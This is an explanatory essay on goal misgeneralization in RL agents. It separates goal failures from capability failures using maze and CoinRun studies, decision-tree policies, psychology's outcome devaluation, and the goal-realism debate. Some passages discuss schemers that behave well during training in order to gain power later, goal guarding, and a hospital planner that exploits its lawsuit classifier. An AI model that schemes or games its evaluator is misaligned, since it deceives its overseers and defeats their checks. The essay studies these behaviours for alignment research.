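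The blind agent is hard to classify. The flight-booking assistant's failure was one of capability because it had no feature for daytime flights and could change only its three weights. The CoinRun agent also lacks a feature it needs, but it receives an image that contains the coin and could learn to detect it. It might learn this much faster than an untrained network would, because it already has filters for colours and shapes. Under the definition, its failure is a goal failure if it does learn much faster, and a capability failure if it takes as long as an untrained network.

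Researchers could measure this by taking an agent trained only with the coin at the end, training it further with the coin in random places, and comparing its progress with that of a new agent. Fast progress would be enough to classify the failure under Shah and colleagues' definition, but it would not show whether the agent had been context-bound or indifferent. To find that out, researchers would have to strengthen the coin signal in the original agent and see whether it turned towards the coin.

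## Hard case: goals defined over features that perception distorts

An agent can pursue a target only through the features its network computes from the image. If its goal is to "reach yellow things", anything that changes how the network represents yellow also changes where the agent goes. Langosco and colleagues trained a maze agent to reach a yellow line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials, so it seemed simply to have learned the wrong goal. They concluded that it had generalized by colour rather than shape, and they saw the same behaviour in several training runs. A reanalysis found that much of this apparent preference depended on what the agent could see.

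### The line that disappeared

The game draws each maze at 512 by 512 pixels, then shrinks the image to 64 by 64 for the agent. In a maze of 25 by 25 squares, each square is then two or three pixels wide. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, checked 100 levels and found that shrinking removed the line in about half of them, but the gem in only about a fifth. Any object still visible covered one to four pixels. So in about half the trials, the agent probably never saw the red line it had supposedly rejected.

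Suppose, as a rough estimate, that each object disappears independently of the other and that the agent has no preference between them, so it goes to whichever object it can see and picks at random if it sees both or neither. It would see both in 40 percent of levels, only the gem in 40 percent, only the line in 10 percent and neither in 10 percent. It would then choose the gem in 65 percent of levels (20 + 40 + 5). Disappearing lines could therefore explain much of the lean towards the gem, but not a figure as high as 89 percent.

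The setup also had smaller flaws. The gem and the line were slightly different shades of yellow, and the red line had a few yellow pixels. Because the line was often invisible, the agent may also have learned a fallback, such as following the left wall until it bumped into something.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek removed these differences by building a simpler game. Its mazes were five squares by five and had no dead ends, so neither object could block the way to the other. All the objects had pure colours, and reaching either one ended the episode. A training run took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours, which let them train more than 1,000 agents.

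They measured skill by the average number of steps an agent took to reach an object, about 4 for a trained agent and 96 for one moving at random. They measured preference separately, by how often the agent reached each object first. An agent on its way to a yellow line accidentally stepped on an invisible object about 20 percent of the time, so they treated a rate of 80 percent as a full preference. The first agent they trained still preferred the yellow gem to the red line, although it could now see both shapes clearly.

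### Seeing yellow through one colour channel

Ramanauskas and Şimşek then trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines a network's starting weights and, here, the levels it trains on. Most kept their skill and strongly preferred the gem to a red line, though several had no preference. When the line was green, many preferred the line and others preferred the gem. When it was blue, some lost their skill.

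The proposed explanation is that the network receives the image as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Pure yellow is full red and full green with no blue, so an agent can find a yellow line on a black background using either the red grid or the green one. Training does not favour either grid.

Suppose an agent relies on the green grid. It can't see a red line on a black background, because pure red contains no green, and a green line looks exactly like the yellow line it trained on. So it should choose the gem over a red line, but choose a green line over the gem. An observer would conclude from the first test that the agent cares about colour and from the second that it cares about shape. An agent that relies on the red grid should do the opposite in both tests.

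To check this, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained another 100 agents on black backgrounds and offered them a red line and a green line. The agents divided roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference, presumably because they used both grids. Agents that leaned towards the green line also tended to prefer the yellow gem to a red line. A straight-line fit between the two preferences accounted for 56 percent of the variation between agents (R² = 0.56). The agents differed only in their seed, so chance in training had largely decided which "goal" each one appeared to have.

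This leaves much unexplained. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the gem, so it may have learned something about shape as well as colour. Another 100 agents trained on a red line against black, where only the red grid carries information about the target. A yellow line looks the same as a red one in that grid, so all of them should have preferred a yellow line to a red gem, but they split about evenly. The researchers have no explanation for this. They suggest, when discussing another test, that agents trained on red may mistake green and blue lines for walls. That might apply here, since a yellow line is partly green.

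Some behaviours were also extremely rare. Among 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one was highly skilled and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. A handful of training runs would almost certainly not have produced such an agent.

Given this result, we should not simply say that the original agent prefers colour to shape. People find those terms natural, but the agent's network may compute neither feature in that form. If it looks for bright patches in the green grid, it pursues the same thing in training and in the test, and our description of its preference depends on which objects we show it.

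### Agents that favour shape

Brown and Young found the opposite bias. Their maze agents, each trained on one coloured shape, tended to prefer objects of the same shape to objects of the same colour. For example, an agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects. There were exceptions, such as an agent trained on a red diamond that strongly preferred red objects to diamonds.

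Resolution may explain the difference from the yellow-line agent. Brown and Young drew each square of the maze with 16 by 16 pixels, enough to tell a cross from a ring. In Langosco and colleagues' largest mazes, an object covered one to four pixels, so it had a colour but hardly any shape.

One score per object predicted these agents' preferences between pairs with 89.73 percent accuracy. That figure is an average over 298 agents, including the original 108 and others that trained with a distracting second object in the maze. It leaves out pairs where an agent chose the two objects almost equally often. The scores describe preferences after the fact, so Brown and Young also tried to predict preferences from an agent's training history alone, with a method they call latent policy gradients.

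The method assigns each object a value:

value = φ · Sw

Here φ is a list of ten numbers, one for each of four colours and six shapes, with a 1 for each feature the object has and a 0 for the rest. The ten numbers in w are hidden variables that training changes. S, the saliency matrix, is a ten-by-ten table that determines how strongly each feature draws on each hidden variable, and it is the same for every agent. The agent is more likely to go to an object with a higher value.

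Instead of training a real network, the method simulates what training would do to w. At each stage it adjusts w in whatever direction makes the agent more likely to reach its training goal, until the goal's value settles at a fixed level. If w starts at zero and there are no distracting objects, the value of any other object φ′ after training on a goal φ_g is this fraction of the goal's value:

(φ′ · SSᵀφ_g) / (φ_g · SSᵀφ_g)

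Sᵀ is S with its rows and columns swapped, and SSᵀ measures similarity between objects. With the values that Brown and Young fitted, training on a red cross gives a blue cross about 63 percent of the red cross's value, and a red diamond only 29 percent. Crosses have the largest entry for a single feature in SSᵀ, 8.9, and red has 4.5. Black has the smallest entry of the colours, 1.6, perhaps because the maze walls are also black.

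The other entries of SSᵀ capture what Brown and Young call feature confusion, where training on one feature changes the value of another. Training on a diamond makes circles more attractive, although no agent trained on a circle, and training on a cross makes rings less attractive. When they left these interactions out of S, the average prediction error rose from 0.151 to 0.177, compared with 0.368 for treating every outcome as equally likely. Feature confusion therefore explains some of the outcomes, but less than the differences in strength between features do.

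An agent trained first on a blue diamond and then on a red cross was still attracted to blue objects and to diamonds. This could be a lasting desire, but the first stage could equally have left the network with filters that respond strongly to blue. Brown and Young trained each agent with only one seed, so we also don't know how much a different seed would have changed any one agent's preferences.

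### Why choices cannot separate seeing from wanting

Whether a feature matters little to an agent or just registers weakly in its perception is not something its choices can reveal. Suppose the value of an object is

value = w · Pφ

where φ lists the object's real features, P is a matrix describing how the agent's perception distorts them, and w gives the weight the agent places on each feature as perceived. This can be rearranged as

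w · Pφ = (Pᵀw) · φ

An experimenter can vary φ by offering different objects and infer the values from the agent's choices. This determines the product Pᵀw, but every pair of P and w with that product predicts the same choices.

Each object has two features, whether it matches the yellow line in colour and whether it matches it in shape. The yellow gem is (1, 0), the red line is (0, 1) and the yellow line is (1, 1). All four agents below value the gem at 2, the red line at 1 and the yellow line at 3. Under Brown and Young's rule for turning differences in value into choices, each agent picks the gem over the red line 73 percent of the time.

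| Weights on colour and shape | What the agent perceives | Choice once its sight is repaired |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | Everything accurately | Gem, 73 percent |
| 2 and 2 | Shape at half strength | Gem and line equally |
| 2 and 4 | Shape at a quarter of its strength | Line, 88 percent |
| 1.5 and 1 | Yellow objects as half line-shaped | Gem, 62 percent |

If the designers wanted lines, the agent with weights of 2 and 1 sees correctly but has the wrong priorities. The agent with weights of 2 and 4 has the right priorities but faulty sight. We couldn't tell the two apart from their choices between objects unless their perception changed. This holds even if we know that both agents plan perfectly, so it adds to the earlier difficulty of separating an agent's goal from its planning.

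The agent's choices do rule out some explanations. If shape affects them at all, the agent can't be completely blind to it. But if P removes shape entirely, the red line is worth 0 whatever weight the agent gives to shape, so that weight has no effect on its behaviour. The yellow-line agent was in this situation whenever the shrinking removed the line.

Brown and Young's saliency matrix S has the same problem, since Sᵀ takes the place of P in their formula. One agent's choices determine only the product Sw. Knowing how hundreds of agents trained narrows the possibilities for S, because how much training on one object changes the value of another depends on SSᵀ. But we could still rotate the hidden variables, adjust S to compensate, and get the same predictions. To choose among these equivalent versions, Brown and Young require every entry below the diagonal of S to be zero. Even SSᵀ is ambiguous,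 because its large entry for crosses, which they interpret as a fast learning rate, could instead mean that the network registers crosses more strongly than other shapes.

Inspecting a network's internals doesn't automatically separate its perception from its goal. Many of the units in Brown and Young's networks pass a positive number on unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. If a researcher doubled all the weights leading into such a unit, along with its constant term, and halved all the weights leading out, the network would still give the same outputs for every possible image. Yet we could describe the change as doubling how strongly the network perceives a feature and halving how much its goal depends on that feature.

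A better test is whether anything else in the network depends on the same signal. Suppose an agent uses its shape signal both to choose a target and to tell walls from openings. Halving the signal would impair both its steering and its choice of target, so we would have good reason to call that a fault in perception. Halving only the weight that shape has in choosing a target would leave its steering alone, so we would have good reason to call that a change of goal. If the network uses the signal only to choose a target, "sees shape faintly" and "cares little about shape" describe the same mechanism.

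Comparing with training can also help, but only if the distortion is new. If a shape signal responds strongly to the yellow line and weakly to the red one, the change of colour has disturbed the agent's perception of shape. If the signal responded weakly to lines throughout training, we have no normal level to compare it with.

### Making a place look like the goal

In some agents, a researcher can change how the agent represents a place without changing how it represents the goal. In *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied an algorithm whose agent receives a target location but no reward. The network learns to encode each place as a vector of length 1, written ψ(s) for a place s and ψ(g) for the goal. It also encodes each action as a vector, and training moves that vector closer to those of the places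 that tend to follow the action. The agent favours actions whose vectors best match the goal's.

The researchers assume that the code for an action equals the average code of the places it leads to, with later places counting for less. They prove that, under this assumption, the agent in effect maximizes the total reward along its path, again with later steps counting for less. The reward at each place s is ψ(s) · ψ(g), the similarity between its code and the goal's, which is 1 if the codes are the same and −1 if they are opposite.

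To test this, they fixed the codes of a small patch in one room of a four-room maze to match the goal's code. The agent visited that room far more often than without the change, and it often detoured into the patch even on runs where it reached the real goal. In a separate experiment, they gave every place in one room the opposite code. The agent avoided the room and found other ways to the goal, both during training and in later tests.

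These edits changed where the agent went without destroying its ability to navigate. But the agent trained with the altered codes and could have learned its detours during training, so the edits don't cleanly test its skill. Editing an agent after training would give stronger evidence. The algorithm also supplies the goal as an explicit input, which the networks in CoinRun and the yellow-line maze never had.

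It is unclear whether the edited patch changed what the agent wanted or what it believed. Bastankhah and colleagues call the similarity an implicit reward, but they also interpret it as the agent's beliefs about where the goal is. Under the first interpretation, the agent had acquired a second goal, while under the second it was looking for its original goal in the wrong place. Further training would normally distinguish the two eventually, because it lowers the similarity of places the agent has explored without finding the goal. The researchers prevented that correction by holding the codes fixed, so the agent would behave in much the same way under either interpretation.

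The experiment shows that changing an agent's perception can redirect it as effectively as changing its goal. The agent's behaviour depends on the angle between ψ(s) and ψ(g), and a researcher can change that angle by altering either one. Rotating every code by the same amount, including the goal's, would change nothing. To change behaviour, a distortion must affect only some places, or affect places but not the goal.

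### Why a flipped image and an invisible line get different labels

Shah and colleagues turned their agent's view upside down and called the result a capability failure. In another case, shrinking the image hid a red line and the agent went to the gem, which counted as a goal failure. Both faults are in the image, before the network computes anything, so their location can't explain why the labels differ. The label more likely depends on how coherent the agent's remaining behaviour looks.

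One way to test this is to keep the fault the same and vary the behaviour. If shrinking the image has removed the line from the agent's view, and we also take the gem out of the maze, the agent has no target in view and may wander until time runs out, which looks like a loss of skill. If we put the gem back, the same agent may head straight for it, which looks like a wrong goal, even though the gap in its image hasn't changed. Some of Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents would be hard to classify even in the empty maze. When both objects were invisible, they still reached one in 38 steps on average, far fewer than the 96 that random movement takes, so they must have had some way of searching.

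Recolouring the line gives a similar result with real agents. Most of them headed skilfully for the gem when the line was changed to red, which looks like goal failure, but some lost their way when it was changed to blue, which looks like capability failure.

The network edits in *Understanding RL Vision* support the same conclusion. An edit that partly blinded the CoinRun network to buzzsaws made the agent run into them more often. A similar edit for enemies moving left raised the share of levels the agent lost to them from 0.16 to 4.69 percent. Langosco and colleagues would count these deaths as capability failures. An edit that blinded the network to coins would presumably leave the agent running to the end wall, which they would count as goal failure. The edits differ in which object the agent can't see and whether missing it kills the agent.

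A fault in an agent's values can also make its behaviour incoherent. Suppose an agent strongly dislikes one room of a maze. If another route leads to its target, it takes the detour, and we would say it is competently avoiding the room. If the only route runs through that room, it may pace outside the door, and an observer who didn't know about the dislike would probably conclude that it was stuck. The fault is in the agent's values both times, but the layout of the maze determines whether it looks like a goal failure or a capability failure.

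The explanation therefore fits both how researchers usually apply the labels and Langosco and colleagues' formal definition, which depends only on reward and the agent's path. It fits Shah and colleagues' definition less well, because that definition requires that quick tuning could make the agent achieve the intended goal. No tuning could recover a line that is missing from the image, so by that definition those trials are capability failures, however purposefully the agent goes to the gem. By contrast, an agent that ignores a red line because it relies on the green grid still has the line in its image, and a little training might teach it to use the red grid.

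Shah and colleagues' definition can separate a fault in the image from a fault in the network, but not a perception fault from a goal fault within the network. Suppose one agent has a weak shape signal and another puts a low weight on shape. Tuning could strengthen the signal or raise the weight, so both agents would count as capable of reaching the line.

Engineers can sort failures by component when they have built perception as a separate part of the system. *StopWatch* (2026) describes a navigation system that searches for a named kind of object. Its perception model reports whether the object is in view and roughly how far away it is. For each failed run, the researchers checked what the model had reported when the system stopped, or when time ran out near the object. Wrong reports about whether the object was visible caused 43 percent of the failures, and wrong distances caused 26 percent.

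Some of those wrong reports were false positives, in which the model reported an object that was not in view. A system that acts on such a report may stop confidently in the wrong place, and someone who saw only its route might think it was looking for the wrong thing. The researchers could call this a perception error because they could read the report. The yellow-line agent provides no such report, because no component outputs "line" or "no line" before another decides where to go.

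## Hard case: policies without a separable objective

Some policies may have no separable objective, so no one could redirect the agent by changing one part without damaging its skill. If a network is only a set of reactions to what it observes, it is hard to say what it would mean for the network to have the wrong goal.

### A policy short enough to read

*Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024) introduced SYMPOL, a method that trains a decision tree with the same reinforcement learning algorithms used to train neural networks. In one experiment, an agent had to cross a small grid containing lava to reach a target square. It could see only a three-by-three patch of squares. During training, the target was always in the top-right corner and the lava never moved. The agent solved this grid consistently.

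Each branching point in the tree checks whether a certain object is in a certain square of the patch, and each path ends in a move. No line of such a tree can specify an objective, because nothing in it compares destinations or predicts where a move will lead. The researchers read the tree and concluded that the agent had essentially learned to keep an empty square on its left, which makes it follow the wall, and to avoid stepping into lava, though it hadn't learned to get around lava.

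They then moved the target and the lava. In one test, the agent followed the wall until it reached the lava and got stuck. In another, the target was on the agent's left, in a normally empty square, and the agent walked past it and again got stuck at the lava. The researchers call this goal misgeneralization, although Langosco and colleagues classed a CoinRun agent that got stuck as a capability failure. The second test seems to contain both failures, since the agent competently followed the wall past its target and then couldn't cope with the lava. But one short set of reactions produced both, and it contains no mistaken target for an engineer to correct.

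We could say that the tree lacks a test for the target, which is a fault in its goal, and a way around lava, which is a fault in its skill. These are reasonable things to add, but they aren't two parts that the tree already has. Some additions would also affect more than the part of the tree where they were made. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* points out that changing a test near the top of a tree can completely change the path that an observation takes through it.

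The researchers also trained a tree on grids where the target and the lava moved around. It solved the new grids, and they published it as code. In words, its rules are:

1. If the target is in the next square to the left, turn left. If it is in the next square to the right, turn right.
2. Otherwise, if there is a wall two squares ahead:
   - if the target is diagonally ahead on the right, move forward, unless there is lava on the right, in which case turn left;
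   - if the target is directly ahead, move forward;
   - if neither is true, turn left.
3. Otherwise, turn right if there is lava directly ahead, and move forward if there isn't.

Here too, no single line states an objective. But four of the seven tests check for the target, and if we changed all four to check for a blue tile, the agent would search the grid as before and step onto a blue tile when it found one. So the target can be changed without affecting the agent's ability to search, even though it is spread over several lines.

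This doesn't work for every target. Suppose we made the four tests check for lava. An agent facing lava, with no wall behind it, would turn right to avoid it. It would then detect lava on its left, turn left to approach it, and repeat this forever. The agent would appear to have lost its skill, although we had only changed its target. The rule for avoiding lava is part of how this agent gets around and also limits what it can pursue.

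So the same method produced one tree with no target to reset and another whose target we can partly reset. The difference came from how varied the training grids were. Neural networks trained on the fixed grid reportedly failed in the same way as the first tree, but nobody can read those networks' rules, so we don't know whether they worked similarly.

### Two candidates for one agent's goal

SYMPOL uses a tree to choose moves and a separate neural network to estimate value during training. Deleting the value network after training would not change the agent's behavior. The CoinRun agent is similarly divided into an "actor" that chooses moves and a "critic" that estimates value. In the test with the permeable end wall, the actor ran through the wall every time, although the critic gave its highest rating to the spot before the wall. If the actor had been choosing moves by the critic's estimates,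 it would have stopped at the wall or come back to it.

We could therefore say that the agent's goal is to go right or that its goal is to reach the wall. The actor has the better claim if we want to predict what the agent will do with its weights fixed, since the critic then has no influence on its moves. The critic matters if training continues. A common training rule judges a move by its advantage,

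advantage = r + γ · V(next) − V(now)

where r is the reward for the move, V is the critic's estimate, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that discounts the future. A positive advantage makes the move more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. Suppose the critic's estimate is 9 just before the wall and 6 just after it. Passing through earns no reward, so with γ close to 1 the advantage is about −3. Further training would discourage the agent from going through the wall, at least until the critic's own estimates changed.

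Langosco and colleagues describe the critic as having a proxy objective of its own, and call the actor's goal a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy". But a value estimate is a forecast of reward, so the critic's peak at the wall could simply be a false forecast that a coin is about to appear there, as one always had in training. On that reading, the agent has a mistaken belief and a tendency to run right that the belief doesn't affect. The agent has no separable objective on either reading. Changing the critic after training would not redirect the agent, and the experiment doesn't show whether changing any part of the actor would.

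### Goals that lie on a spectrum

The agent that Shah and colleagues trained in their monster game kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone. Shields give no reward themselves, so the best policy focuses on shields while monsters remain and on apples afterwards.

Suppose an agent's attraction to shields is b + m when there are monsters and b when there are none. If monsters are nearly always present in training, training determines the sum b + m but barely constrains b. An agent with b = 0 seeks shields only for protection, which is the intended goal, while one with m = 0 seeks them all the time. Shah and colleagues found that their agent was somewhere in between. Agents trained on episodes of 100 steps had experienced a world without monsters, and they picked up shields at about the same rate as a randomly moving agent once the monsters were gone.

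An agent with an intermediate goal can still have a separable objective. The numbers b and m could be stored in one part of the network while another part finds routes to whatever object is most attractive. An engineer could then set b to zero without making the agent worse at finding its way. But the same behaviour could also come from thousands of local reactions in which no number plays the role of b. The spectrum that Shah and colleagues describe concerns what the agent pursues, not how separable its goal is from its skill.

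In another of their games, it is harder to tell whether a behaviour is a goal failure or a capability failure. An agent earns reward for chopping down trees, which grow back faster when more of them are standing. It learns continually, with no separate test. At first it was so bad at chopping that any improvement increased its reward. It then became good enough to cut down nearly every tree, and earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to leave trees standing when they were scarce.

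Shah and colleagues interpret this as a spectrum of goals, from chopping sustainably to chopping as fast as possible. They measured the agent's "affinity" for trees, which is roughly 0 for random behaviour and 1 for always going after trees. A rise in affinity looks like growing skill early in training, but the same affinity looks like a wrong goal when only a few trees remain. It might also show that the agent had not yet learned how trees grow back, which would be a capability failure in Langosco and colleagues' terms. A single learned tendency to go to trees could explain all of this behaviour.

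### How psychologists distinguish habits from goals

Psychologists use outcome devaluation to test whether an animal acts to get a result or merely responds to a situation. Anthony Dickinson, Bernard Balleine and others developed the test in work with rats. A rat first learns to press a lever for food pellets. Then, away from the lever, the experimenters make the pellets unattractive, for example by giving the rat a drug that makes it ill after eating them. Finally, they return the rat to the lever and count how often it presses.

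A rat that presses to get pellets should now press less, while one that presses out of habit should carry on. The lever produces no pellets during the final test, so the rat can't learn then that pressing leads to something nasty. In experiments from the early 1980s, Christopher Adams and Dickinson found that rats pressed less after devaluation, but Adams found that rats with much more training on the lever kept pressing. Two rats could therefore press the lever in the same way for different reasons.

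Dickinson and Balleine counted an action as goal-directed only if it depends on the animal's knowledge that the action produces the outcome and on how much the animal currently values that outcome. Devaluation tests the second condition. Experimenters can test the first by delivering pellets whether or not the rat presses the lever and seeing whether it stops pressing.

The test is easy to apply to a planner with its own reward model: researchers would lower the score for cheese and see whether the agent immediately stopped taking routes that led to it. But most of the networks discussed so far have fixed weights and receive no information about reward, so researchers would have to train them further to make cheese less valuable. They could put a maze agent next to a piece of cheese in a small room and penalize it for touching the cheese until it stopped. They would then fix the weights again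 and test the agent in large mazes where the cheese was many turns away, using a second object that had kept its value as a control. If the agent now ignored distant cheese but still took short routes to the other object, the extra training would have changed its pursuit of cheese without changing its skill.

Further training might teach the agent to avoid cheese only in small rooms, so an agent that still went to distant cheese might have a goal that the training didn't change. If it stopped seeking distant cheese, that might be because one connection from its cheese detector drives its moves at every distance. This wouldn't show that the agent represents cheese as the outcome of its actions, which is what interests psychologists. But it would still be evidence of a separable objective, because changing that connection alone alters what the agent pursues everywhere. An activation edit avoids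 the complications of further training but is less like what was done to the rats.

The SYMPOL tree trained on varied grids has only habits by the psychologists' standard, yet we can give it a new target by changing four tests. If its current target became harmful, the tree would keep going there, because its tests detect the object but not the object's value.

Researchers can also devalue an outcome for a language model by describing the change in the prompt. Shah and colleagues gave the 280-billion-parameter model Gopher ten examples of sums with two unknown values, which the model had to ask for. When they gave it a sum with no unknowns, it asked questions such as "What's 6?" before answering. The prompt included an instruction to give the result once every value was known, so the question served no purpose. This behavior looks much like a habit, but it also fits Shah and colleagues' interpretation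 that the model had a goal of asking the user at least one question before answering.

### Goal realism and goal reductionism

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, doubt that AI systems contain the kind of goals these tests are meant to detect. They are responding to the argument that training is likely to produce a schemer, an AI that behaves well during training so that it can gain power later, because a great many goals would give an AI a reason to scheme and only a few would make it sincerely helpful. Belrose and Pope reply that the number of possible goals of each kind is no evidence of which one training will select. By the same reasoning, neural networks should nearly always memorize their training data and fail on anything new, which they don't.

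The counting argument might hold if goals were more basic than behaviour, so that training in effect picked a goal and the behaviour followed from it. Belrose and Pope call this view goal realism, in which an AI has a "goal slot" and a separate engine for achieving whatever is in the slot. They defend goal reductionism, the view that an AI learns a collection of heuristics triggered by context, and that talk of its goals is a way for people to categorize its behaviour. Belrose later described this part of their essay as "an argument in the alternative", meaning that their case against the counting argument doesn't depend on it.

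They support reductionism with four main premises:

- Training a whole network for a task usually works better than assembling it from reusable parts. A goal slot is also expensive, because the network must keep knowledge that would be useful only for goals it doesn't have.
- Even a system with an explicit inner objective need not behave as if it were pursuing that objective.
- Nothing in the physical world gives a goal perfectly precise content, as the old puzzle about what frogs snap at illustrates.
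- An agent's goal can't change unless its behaviour changes in some possible situation, which suggests that behaviour is more fundamental.

Critics have answered most of these. Training a system as a whole can still produce separate parts, just as evolution shaped whole organisms that have distinct organs. A reductionist could also identify goals with some mechanism inside the network instead of with behaviour. And some goal realists argue that a goal slot can save space. Suppose a general route-finder takes 1,000 units of a network's capacity plus 10 for each target, while a specialized routine takes 110 units and reaches only one target. For a single target, the specialized routine uses less capacity, at 110 units against 1,010. The two approaches use the same amount at ten targets, and for 20 the route-finder needs 1,200 units while the routines need 2,200.

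If the space requirements are roughly as described, each side is right about some networks. A goal slot is useful to an agent with many targets but adds little for one whose target never changes. The SYMPOL trees fit this pattern, but two trees are weak evidence. The argument about space is also informal. Nobody has precisely defined general-purpose search, and one person who makes the argument doubts that search saves space in the network designs of the time.

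Belrose and Pope illustrate their premise about inner objectives with a hospital system. A language model proposes N plans for an operation, a classifier estimates the chance that each will lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and the system picks the plan with the lowest estimate. They expect that if N is very large, the system will find plans that exploit the classifier, such as constantly cleaning the operating room and never operating.

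Suppose that 1 percent of the proposed plans are of this sort and that the classifier always rates them the safest. With N = 10, the chance that at least one appears is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10 percent, so the hospital usually operates. With N = 500, the chance is over 99 percent, so it rarely operates. Considering more plans is an increase in capability, and the classifier is unchanged, but the system now behaves as if it had a different goal.

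This is a good argument against predicting a system's behaviour from its inner objective alone, but it doesn't show that the objective is inseparable from the rest of the system. If engineers replaced the classifier with one that estimates how quickly patients recover, the system would choose different plans from the same list. Goal realism combines two claims, that a separate part sets what the system pursues and that the system coherently pursues whatever that part represents. The hospital system is a counterexample to the second claim but an example of the first, and the first is the one that matters for whether goal failure and capability failure are separate inside the network.

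The premise about behaviour, which Belrose and Pope state as the claim that a change of goal that didn't affect behaviour in any situation would have no practical consequences, is weaker. One of the two corridor agents maximizes a reward for being on the right, and the other minimizes a reward for being on the left. They behave identically but still need different repairs.

### Clean and messy goals

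Belrose and Pope took the phrase "goal slot" from a report on scheming by Carlsmith, who had his own doubts about it. In *“Clean” vs. “messy” goal-directedness*, Carlsmith calls an agent's goal-directedness clean if its cognition divides into a goal and an engine that pursues it. He calls it messy if it emerges from a tangle of heuristics, impulses and desires in which goals are hard to tell from beliefs and capabilities. He admits that the distinction isn't fully clear, since even the cleanest system consists of small computations that have no goals of their own.

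Carlsmith connects messiness with brittleness, which is a matter of degree. The need to cope with many environments favours explicit reasoning about how to reach a goal, while the need to act quickly in a narrow range of environments favours heuristics. A bond trader with the right instincts may do better than one who reasons through every trade, but those instincts could fail in a cryptocurrency market. AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft, adapts flexibly to some changes but is brittle in other ways. Carlsmith thinks that people are somewhere in the middle, and that even AIs somewhat more capable than people may be too.

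To show how values and skills can mix, he imagines two people with similar general abilities applying for a job on a factory farm. Bob loves animals and wants the job so he can donate his wages to animal charities. Fred simply enjoys the work. Fred will probably do the job better, because Bob's compassion makes him gentler with the animals and causes disgust that distracts him. If we could remove Bob's compassion, we would change both his skill and his goal, because he would become a better farm worker and stop caring about the charities.

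This affects what further training does. In *The goal guarding hypothesis*, another part of the report, Carlsmith considers the idea that once a model is aiming at high reward, training can't improve its goal any further and improves only its ability to achieve it. He notes that this makes most sense if goals are cleanly separate from capabilities. In a messy network, training that makes the agent more skilful may keep changing what it values.

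Shard theory, which Alex Turner and Quintin Pope proposed in 2022, describes how a network without a separable objective could arise. Reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, in the circumstances where they were active. For example, a baby who enjoys juice becomes more likely to reach for juice when some is in sight. Turner and Pope call a drive like this, which particular situations activate, a "shard". An agent accumulates many shards, and its behaviour depends on which are active and how strong each one is.

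The maze agent that sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes to the corner fits this description. Suppose its attraction to the cheese is 2/d, where d is the number of steps to the cheese, and its attraction to the corner is always 0.5. It will go to the cheese when the cheese is less than four steps away and to the corner when the cheese is farther. An observer who assumed the agent had a single goal would find it inconsistent, although two simple drives explain every choice.

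Having many drives doesn't settle whether goals are separable from skill. If all the drives use one shared route-finder, an engineer could remove the attraction to the corner and leave an agent that still navigates well. If each drive has its own routines, removing the attraction would also remove the ability to reach the corner. Shard theory also allows a fault that is neither clearly a goal failure nor clearly a capability failure. An agent might have a good drive to pick up shields when monsters are near, and the skill to do so, but the drive might switch on when there are no monsters. Its behaviour would count as a goal failure, but the repair would be to change the trigger.

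### What each view implies for the split

If reductionism is true of a network, nothing inside it corresponds to the distinction between goal failure and capability failure. The two terms then describe patterns in its behaviour, and the way to fix either failure is to train the network to behave differently. Reductionism can't be true of every possible system, because engineers have built planners with separate reward models. It is defensible only as a prediction about networks whose designers don't build in that separation.

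Carlsmith sees the split between goal and capability as a matter of degree, which suggests that researchers could measure it. They could change an agent's target and compare how efficiently it reaches the new target with how efficiently it reached the old one. A ratio of new to old efficiency near 1 would mean that the agent's goal and skill are cleanly separated for that change, and a ratio near 0 would mean that they are thoroughly mixed. Under shard theory, the degree of separation may differ for each of the agent's drives.

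Rajcic and Søgaard would object that any measurement of goals depends on how finely we describe them. They also criticize work that trains classifiers to recognize goal-directedness from networks' activations, using sparse or dense training signals as examples. Such a classifier might detect how a network was trained without finding anything that sets its target. Their point about description applies to the ratio too, since researchers must decide what counts as the same target. But once they have decided, it is a matter of fact whether the agent reaches a blue tile as efficiently as it reached the original target.

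These cases best fit a modest goal realism, on which only some networks have a separable goal. The tree trained on varied grids has a target we can reset, but the fixed-grid tree does not. Even when we can reset the target, whether the tree keeps its skill depends on the new target. It could pursue a blue tile as skillfully as before, but if the target were lava, it would turn back and forth in front of it forever.

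## What editing small agents from the inside has shown

An engineer could give a decision tree a new target by rewriting four of its tests. A neural network has no readable tests, but researchers can edit its activations. Such edits have changed where small game-playing agents head and which routes they take, often without damaging their skill, but none has clearly changed what kind of thing an agent pursues.

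### Channels that track the cheese

The most detailed evidence comes from Mini and colleagues' study of the maze agent that sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes to the top-right corner. The agent's network has 3.5 million weights and 15 convolutional layers. It takes the whole maze as input and has no memory.

Where the routes to the cheese and the corner split, three distances predict the agent's choice with 82.4 percent accuracy, compared with 71.4 percent for always guessing the cheese. The most useful is the distance between the cheese and the corner. Without it, accuracy falls to 75.9 percent. The closer the cheese is to the corner, the more likely the agent is to go to the cheese.

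The straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese also seemed to matter, even after the researchers allowed for the number of steps. These mazes have no loops, so the time to reach the cheese depends only on the number of steps, and an agent whose only goal was to reach the cheese quickly would ignore the straight-line distance. But the effect is small, since leaving that distance out lowered prediction accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points.

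The researchers then examined the 128 channels about halfway through the network and found 11 whose activations tracked the cheese's location. In channel 55, for example, activations are positive where the cheese is and negative elsewhere.

To check that the network uses these channels, the researchers ran it on one maze while replacing the 11 channels' activations with those from another. If the channels convey only the cheese's position, activations from a maze with the cheese in the same place should change nothing, while activations from a maze with the cheese elsewhere should make the agent act as if the cheese were there. Across 200 mazes, the replacement changed the agent's most likely move at the fork in 40 percent of cases when the second maze had the cheese elsewhere, and in 11 percent when the cheese was in the same place. The channels therefore affect behaviour mainly through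 the cheese's position, but they must also carry other information.

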